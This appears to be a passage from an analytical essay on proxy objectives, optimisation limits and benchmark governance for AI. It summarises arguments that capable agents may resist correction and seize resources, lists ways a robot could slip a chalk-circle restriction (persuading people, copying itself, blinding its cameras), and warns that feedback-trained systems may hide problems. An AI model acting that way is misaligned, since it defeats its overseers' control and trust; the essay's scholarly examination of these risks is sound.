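Suppose a head teacher wants pupils to gain both basic skills and curiosity, but has only test scores for basic skills. The value of the lessons is twice the square root of the product of the hours spent on each, so time spent on one is worth nothing without time spent on the other. A teacher on a flat salary is happy to work 40 hours and divides them as the head asks. With a bonus, the teacher would work 50 hours.

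| Pay | Hours on skills | Hours on curiosity | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat salary | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Bonus for test scores | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal bonuses for both | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The weak incentive yields 10 units less than a complete set of measures would, so the head should pay at most 10 for a reliable measure of curiosity. If the measure would cost 15, the head should leave the job incompletely measured and pay a flat salary.

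Holmström and Milgrom also suggested giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. The school could then pay a tutor by results and a teacher by salary. This makes the organisation more complex, but it allows strong incentives where they do little harm.

A flat salary works only if the teacher wants to do a good job anyway. The nearest equivalent for an AI system in training is to keep it close to its original behaviour, as the KL penalty does, and this is similarly useless if the original behaviour was bad.

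### Should there be a limit for general-purpose AI?

The argument that Maier and colleagues make for limiting the optimisation of general-purpose AI has five steps:

1. Training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because models have limited capacity, training data is finite and the optimisation stops short of the best solution.
2. The objective leaves out part of what the developers want.
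3. If the resulting discrepancy has a heavier tail than the goal, enough optimisation harms the goal. With so many omitted dimensions in which things could go wrong, this is a plausible default.
4. Highly capable agents with a wrong goal have reasons to keep themselves running, acquire resources and resist correction, whatever the goal is.
5. Nobody can locate in advance the point where harm begins or the point where people lose control, so developers should stop early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the capacity of their models.

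Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, but one part of step 1, stopping short of the best solution, works against the conclusion. Maier and colleagues recommend the same thing in step 5, and it can be a protection when the objective is wrong.

Step 3 extends results about particular families of distributions to AI systems in general, as Maier and colleagues partly acknowledge. The results show that harm is possible, but whether it is the default depends on the tail of a discrepancy that they say nobody can measure. Test results from recent models don't settle this either. Some of the most capable models have the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests, which is hard to reconcile with steady deterioration, but the tests might miss the failures that matter most.

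Philosophers disagree about step 4. Maier and colleagues cite David Thorstad, who questions what the mathematical theorems about power-seeking show. They also cite a review that finds the popular counterarguments to loss of control unconvincing.

The last step of the argument is the weakest, because a proposed limit can't be shown to leave a margin before harm begins if nobody can locate that point. The limit might already be too late, or it might forgo decades of benefits for no reason. Not knowing where harm begins is a good reason to increase optimisation in stages and check for damage at each one, but it provides no way to determine where to stop.

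### What would a model of extinction have to include?

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine a more extreme claim, that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme, will result in the extinction of humanity." They take no position on whether it is true. They ask what a mathematical model would need to contain before it could tell us anything about the usual argument for it, and they list several conditions:

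- The things people care about, such as happiness or being alive, can't be ready-made variables, because the argument depends on how hard they are to define.
- The agent must be able to modify or dismantle almost anything.
- Extinction must be one of the possible outcomes.
- The agent must have some way round the restrictions that people place on it.

To illustrate the last condition, they imagine a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade someone outside to act for it, copy itself to a nearby computer, damage its own cameras so that it can't see the line, or rub out the chalk. A model in which the circle can't be crossed would rule out all of these by assumption.

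The recommendation-system model fails this test. It treats community well-being as a ready-made variable, nobody in it can die, and the system can't change the limit on resources. The outcomes in Marklund and colleagues' model are too abstract to describe a world with people in it. The two models are still useful for studying the effect of omitting an attribute and the amount of information an objective needs, but neither can show whether extreme optimisation would kill everyone.

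Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model meeting all their conditions would be too complex to solve. Experiments are difficult too, because testing the claim directly would mean building the kind of AI that might be dangerous. If they are right, the theorems don't justify confidently predicting extinction or ruling it out. Their version of the claim also covers only unlimited optimisation, so it doesn't provide the estimate a developer would need to set a limit, which is how much optimisation would be too much.

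### A limit needs a measure too

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a measure for setting limits on AI models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, argues that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower loss means better prediction. Under the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until they could better understand and monitor their models.

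OpenAI also published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own computer code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. A measure shared across models should reveal a change of this size.

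In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replies that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists them. Loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after the stage that loss measures. Developers can change the measured loss by changing how they train the model or format the test. And a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

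The summary includes these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Loss | Score on a general capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.026 lower than o3's, more than a year's progress at the pre-2026 pace, yet it scores 12 points lower on capability. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.

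Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much a cap on perplexity could slow progress. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity has risen about 52% as fast as capability at the frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that the same is true of the leading companies' models, but if it were, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

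All these figures come from a period when nobody was capping loss. Under a cap, companies would have a much stronger reason to look for capability gains that don't lower loss, so loss would probably track capability less closely. That would be a Goodhart effect, which the cap is meant to prevent. But progress without lower loss might also get harder as companies used up the easier improvements, in which case the cap would slow them more than Ivanov's estimate suggests.

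Anthropic proposes to track several things, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. That seems better than tracking loss alone, and since Pachocki's proposal already allowed for other measurements, the two companies disagree less than the dispute suggests. But someone has to specify the limit, so optimising less also involves specifying more. Lorica points out that loss has remained a useful guide to progress while many benchmarks became obsolete, so a broader set of measures will need revising more often.

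Companies are also hard to compare. oaoage notes that each measures loss on its own code, so trends are comparable but levels are not. A common limit would need a common test, and every company would then have a reason to prepare for it.

### Changing the objective along the way

Designers who can change the proxy as they go may not need to specify everything or find the perfect stopping point in advance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a version of their model in which the designers regularly review what has happened and can choose a new proxy or switch the system off. At each review, the designers reward the attributes that add the most value per unit of resources.

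For the recommendation system, that figure is 1 divided by twice the current amount. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and only 0.07 for variety and well-being, so rewarding the first pair makes sense. When all four reach 5, the figure is 0.1 for every attribute, and the designers should stop. Regular reviews have let them reach the best possible result of 20 without ever rewarding more than two attributes at a time.

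Three conditions have to hold:

- The system must not waste resources. Otherwise it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the first review, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.
- It must change things slowly compared with the time between reviews.
- It must not interfere when the designers want to change the proxy or switch it off.

The designers also need a rough idea of all four attributes, including well-being. But they only have to judge which ones matter most at the moment, which is easier than writing a precise score for each that stays accurate under heavy optimisation.

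Marklund and colleagues likewise recommend that the agent learn what people want while it is operating. The engineers on the electricity grid could reject the agent's first attempt to loosen a safety limit, and the agent could ask before trying anything similar. The engineers would then be specifying what to do in the situation they faced instead of in a billion that might arise. This doesn't help if the first mistake is a nationwide blackout, so it is a much stronger remedy for harms that people can notice and undo.

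Feedback can also become a target. Kovarik and colleagues warn that a system trained on people's reactions for long enough is in effect maximising their approval, and might do so by hiding problems from them. They consider methods that revise the objective promising but not a complete solution.

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, apply the idea of revision to regulators. They think that building a harder benchmark, the usual response when one fails, helps only briefly, and that regulators should also ask why the benchmark failed and whether the assumptions behind it were wrong. The management theorist Chris Argyris called this practice double-loop learning. Gasser and colleagues describe the change as a move from oversight as control to oversight as inquiry.

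For a platform that promotes whatever keeps people scrolling, inquiry would mean regular reviews by engineers, outside researchers and users. They would ask who is being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure, as well as whether engagement had gone up. Regulators would keep several measures separate instead of merging them into one score, and would watch for signs that a benchmark was becoming less reliable, such as a sudden jump to near-perfect results, or better scores without better performance in practice.

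Parts of this already exist. The US medical device regulator asks for a plan that sets out in advance how an AI device will change after approval and how the changes will be checked. But a March 2026 report from the US standards agency, cited by Gasser and colleagues, found that monitoring AI systems in use is still much less developed than testing them before release.

Their most practical proposal is a sunset clause, under which a benchmark expires unless someone shows that it still measures what it should. This reverses the usual bias towards keeping old rules and limits how complex the system can become. If a regulator can re-examine 10 benchmarks a year and each approval lasts two years, it can never have more than 20 in force. However, a useful benchmark may lapse because nobody had time to defend it.

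Inflation targets have lasted for decades, so Gasser and colleagues overstate when they call the decay of measures inevitable. They also haven't tested whether inquiry works better than fixed benchmarks. Reviews take time and expertise, and a company could learn to satisfy a panel of reviewers as it learns to pass a test.

One of their own examples suggests that reviewers would need a different kind of test. Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. Repeating the test would have given the same reassuring result. University researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust while the cars drove on ordinary roads.
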